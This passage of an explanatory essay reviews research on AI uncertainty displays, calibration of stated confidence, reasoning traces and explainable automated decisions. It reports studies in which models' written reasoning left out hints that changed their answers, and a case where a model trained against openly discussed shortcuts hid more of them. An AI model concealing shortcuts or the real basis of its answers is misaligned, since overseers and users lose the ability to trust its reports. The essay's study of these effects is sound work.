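| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

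The first-person phrase significantly reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy by about nine points. The impersonal version's effects were smaller and not statistically significant. Neither phrase eliminated overreliance. When the system was wrong, people without the system still did much better, probably because 93% of them searched the internet themselves, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without expressions of doubt.

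The phrase helped even though it didn't indicate which answers were wrong, partly because it made people more careful in general. When an answer was wrong and didn't include the phrase, participants who had seen the phrase on other answers were still right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the group that never saw it.

Indiscriminate expressions of doubt are useful with a system that is wrong half the time, but less so with a more accurate one. Within the first-person group, adding the phrase raised participants' accuracy by about 8 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by about 4 when the system was right. If those effects stayed the same, adding the phrase at random would lower participants' overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 70% of the time. With an accurate system, expressions of doubt have to appear mostly on wrong answers, which requires a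 confidence score that reliably distinguishes them from right ones.

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, a 2023 research roadmap that supports transparency, holds that an uncertainty estimate has to be well calibrated to be useful. The confidence that language models express in words is often poorly calibrated. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models to express confidence in words and found that an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. In their experiments, people relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty.

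The format of uncertainty displays also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays of uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations within an answer and for the whole answer. Participants who saw uncertainty for each token agreed with the AI more often and more confidently, although all groups reported about the same confidence in the AI's answers. More detail about uncertainty can therefore have the opposite of the intended effect.

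Companies also have a commercial reason to hide doubt. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the first-person phrase reduced participants' desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), users rated their search experience 4.2 on average without confidence highlighting, 3.9 when the display marked low-confidence information, and 3.7 when it marked both high and low confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that the preference data developers use for post-training is biased against uncertain text, which supports Almeida's explanation of why post-trained models sound sure.

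### Can readers find the errors?

Showing reasoning has had mixed results. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something. Their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25% when they saw a language model's explanations. But the increase in accuracy doesn't show that people can detect bad reasoning, since explanations of mostly correct answers would also raise accuracy.

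*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how people judged right and wrong answers to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and explanations written after the answer both significantly increased trust in wrong answers, compared with no explanation. Participants who saw traces were good at recognising correct answers but poor at detecting incorrect ones, because the traces made them more confident in both.

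This pattern can make a display look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Readers who accept every answer judge correctly 90% of the time but catch none of the errors. Readers who accept 80 of the 90 correct answers and reject 8 of the 10 wrong ones judge correctly 88% of the time but accept 2 errors instead of 10. A study of transparency needs to report wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected separately.

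Checking a physics solution takes much of the knowledge needed to write one, so many readers can judge only how plausible it sounds. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people's attitudes to AI are a better predictor than demographics of whether they will find errors, and that favourable attitudes increase overreliance. A better layout might also help readers. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes testing whether readers can find the step where an error began and trace which later steps depend on it, which is more useful than asking whether they like the explanation.

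### Does reasoning help a model judge itself?

Written reasoning could also help even if no one reads it, if it improves the confidence figure that follows. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions based on the same backbones. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model's stated confidence was better on every measure. Higher accuracy does not fully explain the advantage. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the ordinary version (57% against 64%), but its calibration error was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643).

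Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the reasoning mattered by removing them one at a time from the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asking the model again for its answer and confidence. The table gives the results on trivia questions.

| Reasoning available to the model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part that assesses confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
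| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives contributed most to calibration, while explicitly reasoning about confidence added little. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but improved its ranking of answers. It then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right. Recalibration could correct much of that overconfidence.

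Prompting was enough to produce the gains, without a new architecture or new weights. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of extended reasoning in the prompt of the ordinary GLM-4 model. On trivia questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Two other models improved less. However, adding the word "Wait" to make reasoning models continue did not reliably improve calibration.

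Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested four reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on five sets of questions. The models' stated confidence was often above 85% even when their answers were wrong.

More reasoning improved calibration where it also improved accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error grew much more. Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy there is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. Longer reasoning raised that confidence by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

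The two studies are compatible because Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues varied how long reasoning models reason. Some reasoning helps a model notice alternatives, but more can reinforce a mistake. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning becomes more internally consistent, which leads the model to report higher confidence. This would fit Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence often follows consistency instead of accuracy. The Yoon and Mei studies both used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

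Mei and colleagues also had a fresh copy of each model criticise the first copy's reasoning and give a new confidence estimate. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially with a prompt to look for flaws, but made Claude more overconfident. An operator would have to test this review separately on each model.

Searching for evidence may help models more than reasoning for longer. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice!*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and longer reasoning made them more overconfident. A system that searched for evidence was right 89.3% of the time. That comparison probably favours search, since a search might find the experts' own assessments. Still, when a model lacks a fact, looking it up is a more direct solution than reasoning for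 longer.

### Does written reasoning show what the model did?

Reasoning is faithful if the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually have to test this through a model's behaviour, because its internal process is hard to interpret. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests that cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert mistakes into it. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the written steps probably did not determine that answer.

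Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would see an argument for the answer but not the hint that had led to it. The reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, which is worrying because longer explanations increase readers' trust.

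These tests don't show that written reasoning is useless. Both *Lie to Me* and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* report that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones. Hints are also unusual, and a model that doesn't mention them when explaining an answer may still describe the steps of a long calculation accurately. But training can make written reasoning less faithful. Google reported in October 2026 that when a training run penalised shortcuts that a model openly discussed, the model left a larger share of its shortcuts unmentioned.

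How much faithfulness matters depends on how the reader uses the reasoning. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, and a reader can open a cited document to see whether it supports a claim. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) takes this view of explanations in general, arguing that they can encourage critical thinking but do not describe the process behind the output. But a reader who can't check the argument and treats it as evidence that the model was careful is relying on faithfulness. Links to sources are therefore a safer form of transparency than the model's account of its own thinking.

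### What a display cannot add

Supporters of new architectures reply that a display can only show information the system already has. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns from its training text to imitate how confident people sound, but not how accurate those people tend to be. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction can improve calibration, but the paper objects that they add it from outside the model, when another kind of model could have it from the start.

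In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a perfect display of GPT-3.5's confidence might have raised readers' AUROC from 0.589 to 0.751, but readers with no knowledge of their own could not have exceeded 0.751 without a better confidence estimate or outside evidence.

This argument shows that the estimate matters, but not that it requires a new architecture. Damani and colleagues' calibration reward made an ordinary transformer's stated confidence much better calibrated on familiar questions, even though the model still expressed that confidence as text. It also makes no difference to users where the probabilities come from if they are equally good.

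The reply's other point, that software acting on a number doesn't use an explanation, is harder to answer. When software sorts a million messages, Jev's lack of explanations has no drawback when the decision is made, and experiments on readers' trust matter only once the software passes a case to a person.

### Contesting a number

People affected by automatic decisions may still want to challenge them. The OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters* gives the example of a system that refuses a loan and must explain its reasoning so that others can check for bias. Suppose the applicant learns only that the model gave a repayment probability of 0.62 and the bank requires 0.70. Even if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the applicant has nothing to dispute. If the bank says the model found no record of a second income, the applicant can send a payslip.

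Institutions that use AI also need reasons for its decisions. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes, head of data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, argues that a decision nobody can explain is already a liability when it affects people or money. Debes also warns that the European Union's AI Act could produce "compliance theater".

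An unfaithful explanation would be such theatre. If the real reason for the refusal was the applicant's postcode, sending a payslip won't help, and the stated reason hides possible discrimination. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* notes that a language model's justification may only sound like a faithful account. A bank therefore has to test the reasons it gives. It can add the missing income to the application, run the model again and see whether the probability rises above 0.70, then repeat the test with a different postcode. These tests work both on models that return only numbers and on models that write explanations, and a fast, inexpensive model makes it practical to run many of them.
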